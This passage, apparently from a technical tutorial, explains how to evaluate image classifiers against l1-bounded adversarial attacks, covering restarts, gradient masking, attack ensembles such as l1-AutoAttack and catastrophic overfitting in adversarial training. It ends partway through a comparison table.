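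Iteration counts are also of little use without k, the number of coordinates selected at each step. Maini and colleagues train with 50 steps and k between 5 and 20, which gives about 625 selections per image. Tramèr and Boneh use 20 steps, but their average k is about 315 if their random percentiles are spread evenly over the range. That gives about 6,300 selections, ten times as many, though each one moves its coordinate less.

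Adaptive settings weaken the rule further. l1-APGD did better with 25 iterations than SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues did with 100. Croce and Hein also trained their l1-robust classifier with only 10 steps of l1-APGD per image, the number that Tramèr and Boneh used for l-infinity on CIFAR-10. But l1-APGD reached a higher loss with 100 iterations than with 25, so an evaluator has little reason to stop at 25.

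### Drawing a random start

Restarting an attack is pointless if its settings are fixed and it always starts from the original image, because it gives the same result every time. Maini and colleagues left one l2 attack out of their restarts for this reason. Their l1 attack would vary even from a fixed start, because it draws k at random. On MNIST, they ran it twice per image by default, once from the original image and once from a random point in the allowed region.

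Drawing a random point is easy under an l-infinity budget, because each coordinate can take any value within its own limit. An l1 budget is shared by all the coordinates, and there are several ways to divide it among them.

One is to draw a point uniformly from the l1 ball:

1. Draw a value for each coordinate from a Laplace distribution, which gives a random sign and an exponentially distributed magnitude.
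2. Divide all the values by their l1 norm, so that the magnitudes add up to 1.
3. Multiply them by ε · U^(1/d), where U is a random number between 0 and 1.

The factor U^(1/d) makes the density uniform throughout the ball. With d = 3,072, half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of its radius, so a uniform start almost always uses nearly the whole budget. It also spreads that budget thinly across the coordinates. At a budget of 12, the average change per coordinate is 0.004, about one colour level, and the largest is typically about 0.03. Clipping to the box then removes the part of any change that falls outside it. This matters most for MNIST, where most coordinates start at exactly 0, so clipping removes the half of their changes that point downwards.

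Another way is to draw noise that exceeds the budget and project it, which sets most coordinates to zero through soft thresholding. Laplace noise has exponentially distributed magnitudes, and the amount by which such a magnitude exceeds a threshold, when it does, has the same distribution as the original magnitude. So if the average magnitude before projection is b, the surviving changes also average b, and about ε/b of them survive. The table compares the starts at a budget of 12, ignoring the box.

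| Starting point | Coordinates changed | Average change among them | Typical largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | – | – |
| Uniform in the l1 ball | 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Laplace noise with b = 0.1, projected | about 120 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Laplace noise can therefore give a dense or a sparse start, depending on whether the attacker rescales or projects it. Gaussian noise behaves similarly. With a standard deviation of 1 and an exact projection onto the allowed set, about 50 coordinates remain nonzero if the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

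The first few iterations erase most of a dense start. Suppose SLIDE begins at a uniform random point with an l1 norm of 12 and selects 31 new coordinates at each step. Each step adds 3.06 to the norm, and the projection then removes 3.06, nearly all of it from the thousands of tiny initial changes. After four steps, less than 1 of the original 12 remains, whereas nearly half of the sparse start in the table would remain. The dense noise can still affect the result because it influences the early gradients, which determine the first coordinates that the attack selects. But if those gradients hardly differ between starts, the runs will tend to end in similar places.

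Which starting point works best for l1 attacks is an open question. Neither Tramèr and Boneh nor Croce and Hein compare different kinds of starting point or specify the distribution they use. SLIDE's published pseudocode starts at the original image, so the restarts in Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation must depend on something the pseudocode omits. A new implementation could sensibly mix the starts, with one run from the original image and the others divided between dense and sparse noise.

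### What restarts can achieve

An evaluator who runs an attack several times should count an image as robust only if every run fails on it, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose three runs attack four images, A to D, that the classifier labels correctly. The first run breaks A and B, the second breaks A and C, and the third breaks only A. The runs leave accuracies of 50%, 50% and 75%, which average 58%, but the robust accuracy is 25% because only D survives all three.

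The same rule saves computation, because later runs can skip images that an earlier run broke. For example, the l2-trained classifier of Augustin and colleagues labels 911 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack and 488 after one run of SLIDE. Ten runs therefore need at most 911 + 9 × 488 = 5,303 attacks on single images, instead of 10,000. Within a run, the evaluator should check the label at every iteration, since the attack may reach an adversarial example and then move off it. The check adds almost no computation, because the attack has already run the classifier on that image.

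If one run breaks an image with probability p, then n runs with independent random starts break it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Restarts therefore help most on images that the attack breaks occasionally. They add little on images it nearly always breaks and nothing on images it never breaks. Its failure on those images may be due only to its k, its step size or the gradients it relies on.

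Robust accuracy depends on how the attack's chance of success in each run varies between images. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images have a 90% chance of breaking in each run, 100 have a 5% chance and 600 have none. The expected robust accuracy is 72.5% after one run, 66.0% after ten and 61.3% after forty. The first few runs break nearly all the easy images, and accuracy then falls slowly towards 60%, which is the limit of this attack and may be well above the true robust accuracy.

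Maini and colleagues found that using up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across all their models and attacks. Restarts especially helped attacks that use no gradients.

Restarts can also distort a comparison between defences. Maini and colleagues compared one of their MNIST models with Tramèr and Boneh's published figures, and ran no restarts because they found none mentioned in the earlier work. Against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks combined, their model kept 65.2% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's best. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper gives the same 52.4% and reports 40 restarts for its gradient attacks. With ten restarts and a larger set of attacks, the accuracy of Maini and colleagues' model fell to 58.4%, which removes about half of its lead, although the other model was not tested against the additional attacks. On CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used 20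 restarts, the lead was only 2.1 points to begin with.

### One run compared with several

Croce and Hein ran several attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers at low and high compute budgets, which shows the effect of restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the classifiers, at an l1 budget of 12 and with 100 iterations per run. B&B is the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image the classifier already labels differently and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

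| Classifier | SLIDE, 1 run | SLIDE, 10 runs | l1-APGD, 1 run | l1-APGD, 5 runs | B&B, 1 run | B&B, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l1 | 66.6 | 65.9 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Trained against l2 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 32.9 |
| Trained against l-infinity | 19.7 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 18.7 | 10.4 |
| Gradient masking | 33.3 | 22.5 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 72.6 | 59.3 |

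The benefit of restarts for SLIDE depended strongly on how the classifier had been trained. Ten runs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on the four classifiers trained on l1 perturbations, alone or with other kinds, but by 4.2 to 10.8 points on the other eight.

If SLIDE's single run is counted as the first of the ten, the other nine runs broke 15% of the images that had survived it on the l2-trained classifier in the table. By the formula for repeated runs, they would have broken 37% if every survivor had had a 5% chance of being broken per run, so most survivors must have had a smaller chance. On the l1-trained classifier, the nine runs broke only about 1% of the survivors. Yet at least 62 of the 1,000 images withstood all ten SLIDE runs even though another attack found an adversarial example within the budget. SLIDE had almost no chance of finding these examples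 from any of its starting points.

Using a better attack helped more than adding restarts. One run of l1-APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than ten runs of SLIDE on 11 of the 12 classifiers, with a tenth of the iterations. The exception was the classifier with gradient masking. On the other 11, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 4.6 points and was one point or less on six, so ten restarts brought SLIDE close in many cases. All the SLIDE runs used k = 31, and some might have done better with another value.

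l1-APGD gained from restarts too, though usually less. Five runs instead of one lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points on 11 classifiers and by 9.2 on the classifier with gradient masking. An evaluator who runs even this attack only once can therefore overstate robustness by a few points.

B&B gained more than l1-APGD on every classifier, between 2.5 and 13.3 points, though it had ten runs and l1-APGD had five. Its starting points may explain part of the difference. Croce and Hein started it from random CIFAR-100 photographs, which differ from each other far more than two random points in a small l1 ball around one image. A new photograph can lead the attack to a different part of the decision boundary, and often to a different wrong label.

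### Longer runs or more of them

By default, B&B runs once for 1,000 iterations. Croce and Hein report that ten runs of 100 iterations gave much better results, though they do not give the figures for the single long run. Once the attack settles on one stretch of the boundary, further iterations can only refine the perturbation there, while a restart can reach another stretch.

Some attacks work better with longer runs. Croce and Hein also tested ALMA, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and has no option for restarts. When they raised its iterations from 100 to 1,000 and adjusted one of its other settings to match, robust accuracy fell by 3.6 to 12.8 points on 11 of the 12 classifiers. EAD, which Tramèr and Boneh had used to check SLIDE, gained less from ten times as many iterations. Robust accuracy fell by 0.8 to 10.5 points on 11 classifiers, but the gain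 was two points or less on half of the 12.

On the remaining classifier in each case, the longer run did slightly worse, with robust accuracy rising from 74.5% to 75.0% under ALMA and from 25.1% to 26.2% under EAD. This can happen because the longer run's results replace the shorter run's, and an attack on a different schedule may miss examples it found before. Adding a restart can never raise the measured accuracy, because every earlier success still counts. Evaluators who try a longer run should likewise keep the shorter run's successes.

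### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 gradient computations per image. They could pay for one run of 1,000 iterations, ten of 100 or forty of 25. A direct way to choose is to compare two runs of N iterations with one run of 2N, which costs the same:

1. Tune the attack's settings on separate images, as for SLIDE's k and step size.
2. On about 200 of those images, run the attack twice with N = 100 and once with 200, and count how many images each option breaks.
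3. If the longer run breaks clearly more, double N and compare again.
4. Otherwise, keep N and spend the rest of the computation on restarts.

The first comparison takes 80,000 gradient computations, 8% of the maximum for the full evaluation of 1,000 images. A difference of two or three images out of 200 is too small to be conclusive. In a tie, more runs are the better choice because they can use different starting points, values of k or losses.

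Croce and Hein's results suggest that varying the loss between restarts helps. On a classifier that Madaan and colleagues trained against attacks in three norms, robust accuracy was 54.7% after one run of l1-APGD with cross-entropy and 54.2% after five. Five more runs with another loss, which aims at particular wrong classes, lowered it to 51.9%. Ordinary restarts usually bring smaller gains as their number grows, so five more runs with cross-entropy would probably have achieved much less. The standard l1-AutoAttack ensemble runs l1-APGD five times with each loss, for 100 iterations per run.

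The time per iteration differs between attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small network, 100 iterations took 27 seconds for l1-APGD and 149 for B&B. On ImageNet, the times were 254 and 3,612 seconds. An evaluator could therefore run l1-APGD five times in the time B&B takes to run once on CIFAR-10, and fourteen times on ImageNet. B&B gains more from each restart, but a time limit may allow far fewer of them.

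### Checking whether the attack has converged

A simple check is to double the number of iterations, then the number of runs, and see whether robust accuracy still falls. If either change makes the attack succeed on many more images, the original evaluation was too short, and the evaluator should keep the larger setting and double it again.

It is best to increase the iterations and the restarts separately, because the two changes test different things. More iterations help if the runs ended before the search had finished, and more restarts help if the result depends on the starting point.

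With SLIDE, a run of 200 iterations continues the run of 100 if the start and settings are the same, so it breaks every image the shorter run broke and possibly more. With l1-APGD, the schedule depends on the number of iterations, so the evaluator has to run the attack again from the beginning, and the new run may miss images that the old one broke. In both cases, the useful number is how many images the new run breaks that all earlier runs missed.

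On 1,000 images, a reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the iterations or restarts breaks fewer than five more images (half a percentage point). Both evaluations use the same images, so the sampling error of about three points does not apply to this comparison. It does apply when the final robust accuracy is used to estimate accuracy on other images.

Doubling the number of runs to check whether an attack has converged can miss rare successes. Suppose 100 images each have the same small chance of breaking in each run. Going from 10 runs to 20 would break about 24 more images if that chance were 5%, about 9 more at 1%, and about 1 more at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the evaluation would appear to have converged even though nearly all the images were still unbroken.

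The check also can't detect a bad setting that every run shares. On Croce and Hein's l1-trained classifier, ten runs of SLIDE at k = 31 barely improved on one, so that setting would probably pass. Yet a single run at k = 92 did better than all ten together.

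## Checking the result with attacks that work differently

An l1 attack can pass every convergence check and still miss most adversarial examples, because extra iterations and restarts rely on the same gradients. Detecting gradient masking requires an attack that doesn't rely on those gradients.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case in an MNIST classifier trained to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. They ran SLIDE with 100 steps and 40 restarts at an l1 budget of 10, then repeated the test with the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for this classifier and two others. The last column also includes a third attack, EAD.

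| Classifier | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack | All l1 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| Trained against l-infinity | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Trained against l1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |

Training against l-infinity perturbations raised l1 robust accuracy from 13.0% to 66.9% when measured with SLIDE alone. Under all the attacks combined, the trained classifier did no better than the undefended one. The same problem appeared with l2 attacks on the trained classifier, so it was not specific to SLIDE. The classifier's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under a gradient-free attack.

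The cause is in the network's first layer. Most of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight and act as thresholds. In the original model by Mądry and colleagues, one of the three computes roughly max(0, 1.34(x − 0.3)), where x is the value of one pixel. Its output and slope are both 0 for every x up to 0.3. Another filter has its threshold at 0.7.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, nearly all of them either 0 (background) or 1 (part of the digit). An l-infinity attack can raise a background pixel to 0.3 at most, so it never switches on a threshold filter. Within that range the loss is flat but smooth, and PGD can climb it. An l1 attack can raise the same pixel to 1, which switches the filter on and can change the label. But the filter's slope is zero at the original image, so the gradient there doesn't reflect this effect. Only the filters with small weights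 still respond to background pixels, so they alone determine which of those pixels SLIDE selects. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images, it rose in sharp steps, and the adversarial example lay in a direction orthogonal to the one PGD had taken.

Changing k does not help, because k determines how many pixels move and how far, but not how the gradient ranks them. With a budget of 10, an attacker can push at most 33 background pixels past the 0.3 threshold. A large k spreads the budget over more pixels than that, so many stay below the threshold. A small k can push a few pixels past it in one step, but the attack picks them using gradients that do not reflect the threshold.

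Restarts have the same problem. A random start drawn uniformly from the l1 ball changes each pixel by about 0.013 on average, and the largest change is typically about 0.09, so every background pixel still starts below 0.3. A sparse start can push a few random pixels past the threshold. The gradient then shows whether those pixels matter, but it still gives no useful information about the hundreds that remain at 0.

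Masking can be harder to spot than in this example. Tramèr and Boneh trained another MNIST classifier on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. Its robust accuracy was similar under three l1 attacks, at 66.3% for SLIDE, 62.4% for EAD and 68.6% for the Pointwise Attack. But the attacks broke different images, and together they lowered robust accuracy to 53.9%.

### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

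SLIDE and l1-APGD try to raise the loss within a fixed l1 budget ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The evaluator counts an image as broken if the l1 norm of that perturbation is at most ε, so one run gives a robust accuracy for every budget.

Many of these attacks minimise a sum of the form

‖δ‖₁ + λ · (penalty while the label is still correct).

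If the weight λ is too small, the attack keeps the perturbation small but never changes the label. If λ is too large, the attack changes the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attacks differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off.

EAD, the elastic-net attack, is named after the penalty it puts on the perturbation, a mix of the l1 norm and the squared l2 norm. After each gradient step, it applies soft thresholding, as the l1 projection does, but the penalty rather than the budget determines the threshold. EAD is slow because it tries several values of λ in a binary search and runs a full optimisation for each. In Croce and Hein's tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 105 seconds with nine values of λ, while SLIDE took 25.

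The primal-dual attack in *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) avoids the repeated optimisations by adjusting λ during a single run. Matyasko and Chau describe it as a game in which one player changes the perturbation to lower the sum and the other changes λ to raise it, so λ grows as long as the label stays correct. The l1 norm has no derivative at zero, so the attack handles the norm with a proximal step, which for l1 is again soft thresholding. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, also adjusts its penalty weight within one run and took 25 seconds in the same test.

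FMN, which has no λ, takes a gradient step and projects the result onto a ball. The ball's radius shrinks while the model misclassifies the image and grows while it classifies the image correctly. FAB treats the decision boundary near the current image as flat, finds the nearest point on that flat boundary inside the box, and moves there with a bias towards the original image. Its targeted version repeats this for each of nine wrong classes.

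The Brendel-Bethge attack (B&B) needs a starting image that the classifier already gets wrong, which it usually finds by adding uniform noise until the label changes. Croce and Hein cite an earlier report that this step fails and makes the attack crash, so they started from photographs instead. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) measured how the starting image affects the l0 version of the attack. On Croce and Hein's l1-trained classifier, B&B succeeded on only 27.6% of images with its default start, even with no limit on perturbation size, and on all of them when it started from misclassified images.

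All six of these attacks use gradients, so gradient masking can defeat them too. They are useful as a check because they compute gradients at different points and fail in different ways.

### Attacks that use no gradients

The Pointwise Attack starts from a misclassified image and resets coordinates to their original values, one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. It needs only the predicted label. The threshold filters on MNIST don't stop it, because many background pixels start above the threshold and the attack only has to test which ones it can reset. But it was designed to minimise the number of changed coordinates, not their total change, and it tends to be weak on colour photographs. It is also slow on large images, so Croce and Hein left it out of their ImageNet tests.

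Square Attack uses the class scores as well as the label. It existed only for l2 and l-infinity, so Croce and Hein adapted the l2 version. Each iteration of l1-Square works as follows:

1. Choose two square windows of equal size at random positions in the image.
2. Set every change in the second window to zero, which frees the budget it was using.
3. In each colour channel, add a fixed pattern with a random sign to the changes in the first window. Rescale the result so that it uses all the budget from the two windows, plus an equal share of any budget that was unused.
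4. Multiply the whole perturbation by three and project it exactly onto the allowed set.
5. Keep the new image if it reduces the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival.

The windows shrink on a fixed schedule. Steps 1 to 3 follow the l2 version but use l1 norms. Step 4 replaces clipping, which worked poorly for l1.

With 5,000 queries per image, l1-Square gave a lower robust accuracy than the Pointwise Attack on all 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It also beat ZO-ADMM, a black-box attack that minimises the norm. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples but could not bring their l1 norm below 12 in 5,000 queries.

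### How the families compare

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of Croce and Hein's classifiers at a budget of 12. Each gradient attack had one run of 100 iterations, except EAD, which had nine times as many.

| Attack | Trained against l1 | Trained against l2 | Trained against l-infinity | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| l1-APGD | 61.3 | 37.1 | 13.1 | 41.4 |
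| B&B | 62.4 | 42.1 | 18.7 | 72.6 |
| EAD | 64.6 | 48.9 | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| ALMA | 65.0 | 50.7 | 18.4 | 74.5 |
| FAB | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.1 | 78.9 |
| l1-Square | 71.8 | 56.8 | 34.5 | 20.2 |
| Pointwise | 79.7 | 73.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 |

On the first three classifiers, l1-APGD is the strongest attack and the two gradient-free attacks are the weakest. This order is normal because a gradient attack uses more information. On 11 of the 12 classifiers, l1-Square left robust accuracy between 8 and 23 percentage points higher than one run of l1-APGD did.

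The exception is the last column, the gradient-masking classifier of Xiao and colleagues. Its layers keep only their k largest activations and set the rest to zero (this k is a number of network units, unrelated to the attack's k). A tiny change to the image can change which units stay active and make the loss jump, and the gradient on one side of a jump is a poor predictor of the loss on the other. FAB barely lowered this model's accuracy, while l1-Square lowered it far more than any other attack in the table.

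The masking here is less complete than on MNIST, since ten runs of SLIDE did much better than one. The extra runs probably helped because different starting points meet different jumps. An evaluator therefore can't rule out masking just because restarts help.

The choice of gradient-free attack also matters. On this classifier, the Pointwise Attack did worse than a single run of SLIDE (36.2% against 33.3%), so an evaluator who compared only those two would have seen nothing unusual.

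### l1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed ensemble, l1-AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- l1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, five runs of 100 iterations;
- l1-APGD with a targeted loss, five runs of 100 iterations;
- targeted FAB, nine runs of 100 iterations;
- l1-Square, 5,000 queries.

The targeted loss, called T-DLR, is a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes a classifier extremely confident and can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy to almost nothing, but it does not change the ratio. T-DLR therefore protects against this simple kind of masking.

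An image that survives the whole ensemble requires about 7,350 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes. Square uses 5,000 of the forward passes. The table shows the robust accuracy under each attack alone, then under the whole ensemble.

| Classifier | l1-APGD, cross-entropy | l1-APGD, T-DLR | FAB | l1-Square | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l1 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
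| Trained against three norms (Madaan and colleagues) | 54.2 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 51.9 |
| Trained against l2 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained against l-infinity | 9.9 | 9.9 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 8.3 |
| k-winners-take-all | 32.2 | 33.4 | 78.6 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

Two attacks can have similar success rates but succeed on different images. On the l2-trained classifier, the two versions of l1-APGD reduced robust accuracy to 34.7% and 34.5% separately, and to 31.1% together, so each broke more than 30 images that the other missed.

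FAB and Square usually add very little to this pair. On 11 of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, they lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the twelfth, a k-winners-take-all classifier, they lowered it from 27.2% to 16.9%. The gradient attacks were still useful on that model, since the ensemble broke 33 images that Square alone had missed. Most of the ensemble's passes therefore go to attacks that rarely change the result, in order to guard against gradient masking.

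Croce and Hein compared the ensemble with the pooled successes of five other attacks: EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and Pointwise. The pool had more than twice the ensemble's budget. At ε = 12, the ensemble did better on seven of the 12 classifiers, tied on one and lost on four. One of the losses was on Croce and Hein's own l1-trained classifier, where robust accuracy was 60.3% under the ensemble and 59.7% under the pool. Ten runs of B&B alone reached 59.9%.

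They suggest that this classifier had slightly overfitted to l1-APGD, the attack they had trained it with. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference is only six images in 1,000, and it disappeared at a budget of 8, where both gave 70.6%. The ensemble also lost by slightly more, 0.7 points, on a classifier by Xu and Yang, who did not train with l1-APGD. It is safer to conclude that the ensemble can miss a few images on any model. Evaluators who trained a model on one of the ensemble's attacks have an extra reason to add an attack from outside it. B&B was the best of these additions.

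### Benchmarks of attacks

Researchers who introduce a new attack usually choose the models, settings and amount of computation used to test it. To compare attacks on equal terms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks in *AttackBench*, using five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They kept the default settings and limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

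They scored each attack on its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the budget at which the best attacks together reach zero accuracy, and A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_best),

where A_best is the area when every image counts with the smallest perturbation that any attack found for it. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 20, A_best is 6 and A is 7.2, the score is 10.8/12 = 90%.

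The table gives average scores in percent and runtimes in seconds for leading l1 attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 time | ImageNet score | ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2 | 280 | 97.3 | 339 |
| l1-APGD | 90.9 | 892 | 98.0 | 1,086 |
| l1-APGD, targeted | 85.4 | 861 | 94.8 | 990 |
| ALMA | outside the top five | – | 92.5 | 359 |
| EAD | 70.0 | 277 | 90.7 | 78 |

PDPGD came first on CIFAR-10 and l1-APGD on ImageNet, but PDPGD took only a third of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to l1-APGD, which works at one budget at a time. Cinà and colleagues split its 2,000 passes among several budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeded. Someone who only wants robust accuracy at ε = 12 could use all the passes at that budget. The ranking is therefore a better guide for measuring robust accuracy across many budgets than at a single one.

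The same attack could also score very differently in different software. l1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original implementation but only about 26% in the ART library. The ART version scored lower because it started five runs at each budget by default instead of one. The benchmark limited total computation, so these restarts used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried small budgets. B&B in the Foolbox library changed the label of only 38% of CIFAR-10 images, whatever the size of the perturbation, so its low score is weak evidence about the method itself.

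The more recent ensembles of Scionis and colleagues cover four norms and did at least as well as l1-AutoAttack with 12,000 queries. Some attacks in these ensembles received only 100 to 200 queries, although 1,000 were available, because running them for longer rarely reduced the perturbation. This supports using computation on a variety of attacks. However, Scionis and colleagues chose the members from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which typically rely on gradients, and AttackBench excludes gradient-free attacks. High scores in these two comparisons therefore don't show that an attack would work against masked gradients, and an evaluator who uses one of the newer ensembles should still add l1-Square.

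### A checklist

The tests below are listed in order of increasing compute. The evaluator should keep a running list of the images broken so far and, for each new attack, check which images it adds to the list as well as how many it breaks in total.

1. **Remove the budget.** Run the main attack with an l1 budget so large that only the box limits it. Robust accuracy should fall to almost zero, because the attacker can then replace the image entirely. If it doesn't, the code has a bug, the starting point is unsuitable or the gradients are masked, and figures at smaller budgets mean little until the evaluator knows which.

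2. **Run l1-APGD at the real budget, with both losses.** If the second loss breaks many images that survived several runs with the first, the choice of loss was limiting the attack. The evaluator should keep both. If neither loss lowers accuracy much, the model may be robust or its gradients may be useless, and the next test helps to tell these apart.

3. **Run l1-Square with 5,000 queries.** Robust accuracy should be clearly higher than under l1-APGD, by roughly 8 to 23 points if the model resembles Croce and Hein's. A lower figure is strong evidence of masking. If the figure is higher but Square still breaks more than about five new images in 1,000, the gradient attacks have a blind spot or need better settings. On images with many coordinates at exactly 0 or 1, such as MNIST, the Pointwise Attack is a cheap addition.

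4. **Run a minimum-norm attack, such as FMN or PDPGD.** Count only perturbations within the budget. If it breaks many new images but Square breaks hardly any, the gradients are usable and the main attack probably searched badly. Its number of iterations, its starting points and, for SLIDE, its k and step size are the first things to revisit.

5. **Run the full l1-AutoAttack.** If it breaks noticeably more images than the earlier tests combined, those tests were too weak, and the evaluator should find out which part made the difference. If it breaks almost nothing new, the result is more credible, though still only an upper bound.

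6. **Add B&B from misclassified photographs, in several short runs.** This matters most if the model's training used l1-APGD. A few new images in 1,000 are normal. A large number would suggest that the model has learned to resist the ensemble's way of searching.

7. **If the families still disagree, attack the cause.** The evaluator should find the component that masks the gradients and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing them, while still checking success on the real model. For the MNIST classifier, this would mean giving the threshold filters a slope below 0.3. If accuracy then falls sharply, the earlier figure reflected the masking. If it does not, the approximation may be poor, so the lowest accuracy from all the attacks combined remains the best available bound.

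## What happens when a model is trained on a weak l1 attack

A weak attack in an evaluation makes the model's measured robust accuracy too high. In adversarial training, the attack produces the images that the model learns from, so a weak one can leave the model defenceless against stronger attacks.

### The inner attack and the outer update

Adversarial training searches for weights θ that

minimise, over θ, the sum over all training images of max L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i),

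where each δ_i ranges over the allowed set of the image x_i. Training alternates between two steps. For each batch of images, an inner attack holds the weights fixed and looks for perturbations that raise the loss. An outer update then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

The inner attack has to be short because it runs on every image in every epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a ten-step attack takes 500,000 gradient computations per epoch. Tramèr and Boneh say that training on weak attacks gives no robustness, but strong optimisation attacks take too much computation to use in training.

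The outer update lowers the loss only at the points the attack reached. If these are close to the worst points in the allowed set, the model has to become more robust to lower the loss. If the attack is weak, the loss can also fall because the attack starts to miss high-loss points, and the training procedure does not distinguish this from a gain in robustness.

Suppose, for example, that the loss rises steeply when any of 310 harmless coordinates starts to change, but levels off after a small movement. Ten SLIDE steps with k = 31 select at most 310 coordinates, so the attack could select only these harmless ones, leaving the other 2,762 unprotected. Real models may not fail in exactly this way, but nothing in the training loss discourages it.

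### The collapse under ten-step SLIDE

Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ten-step SLIDE with k = 31 and a budget of 12. Over 30 epochs, they measured its accuracy under the training attack and under l1-APGD with 100 iterations. At first, the classifier resisted both attacks. Around training iteration 4,000, accuracy under l1-APGD dropped abruptly to almost zero, while accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. If each batch held 128 images, a common size, the drop happened about a third of the way through training.

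This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model overfits to the attack used in training. Accuracy under l1-APGD collapsed on both training and test images, whereas ordinary overfitting appears as a gap between the two. Wong and colleagues had described a similar collapse in l-infinity training with a single-step attack. The l1 collapse is more surprising because SLIDE took ten steps.

Someone who monitored only the training attack would see nothing wrong and might select a checkpoint from after the collapse. Running 100 iterations of l1-APGD on 200 held-out images after each epoch would reveal the drop. This check takes 20,000 gradient computations, 4% of what the training attack uses in an epoch.

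Croce and Hein found two ways to prevent the collapse. One was to raise SLIDE's k to 5% of the coordinates, about 154, which gave a final robust accuracy of around 50%. The other was to train on ten steps of l1-APGD, starting with the same 5%. The resulting classifier kept 59.7% accuracy against the pooled successes of five competing attacks, and 60.3% against l1-AutoAttack. The ten-point gap between the two methods is approximate because Croce and Hein do not name the attack behind the 50% figure.

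They attribute the gap to SLIDE being weaker at k = 5%, because raising k above 1% usually weakened it in their tests. But on three of the four classifiers trained on l1 perturbations, which are the most relevant here, it was stronger at 3% than at 1%. The tests did not include 5% and used 100 iterations instead of ten, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

### Earlier failures

Tramèr and Boneh's model overfitted to SLIDE with a constant percentile, so they switched to random percentiles and 20 steps. They did not report which change mattered more.

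Maini and colleagues had a worse result with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on l1 perturbations. Its robust accuracy was below 8% at a budget of 12, although the training attack used 50 steps and a random k. A collapse can therefore occur even with many more than ten steps. Croce and Hein also cite a 2020 study by Liu and colleagues, in which robust accuracy under the B&B attack was less than half of that under the l1 attack used in training.

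Training on a weak l1 attack can leave a model less resistant to l1 attacks than training only on l2 perturbations. In Croce and Hein's tests, the three classifiers trained only on l2 perturbations kept between 24.0% and 31.0% accuracy under l1-AutoAttack at the same budget.

### Too little variety or too few coordinates

Croce and Hein have no final explanation, but they suspect that l1 PGD produces perturbations of nearly the same sparsity throughout training, so the model is never trained on the rest of the allowed set. l1-APGD would avoid this because it adapts k to each image.

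*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) finds that l1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l-infinity training, and links this to coordinate descent, its term for steps that move only the top k coordinates. These steps strongly favour sparse perturbations, so the model can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to denser ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that Jiang and colleagues found that l1-AutoAttack produced non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE had missed.

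According to Croce and Hein, the model needs to be trained on perturbations of varied sparsity, while Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that it needs dense ones. The table compares the training runs.

| Training attack | Coordinates moved per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, Croce and Hein | 31 | Collapse |
| SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh | 31, the default | Overfitting |
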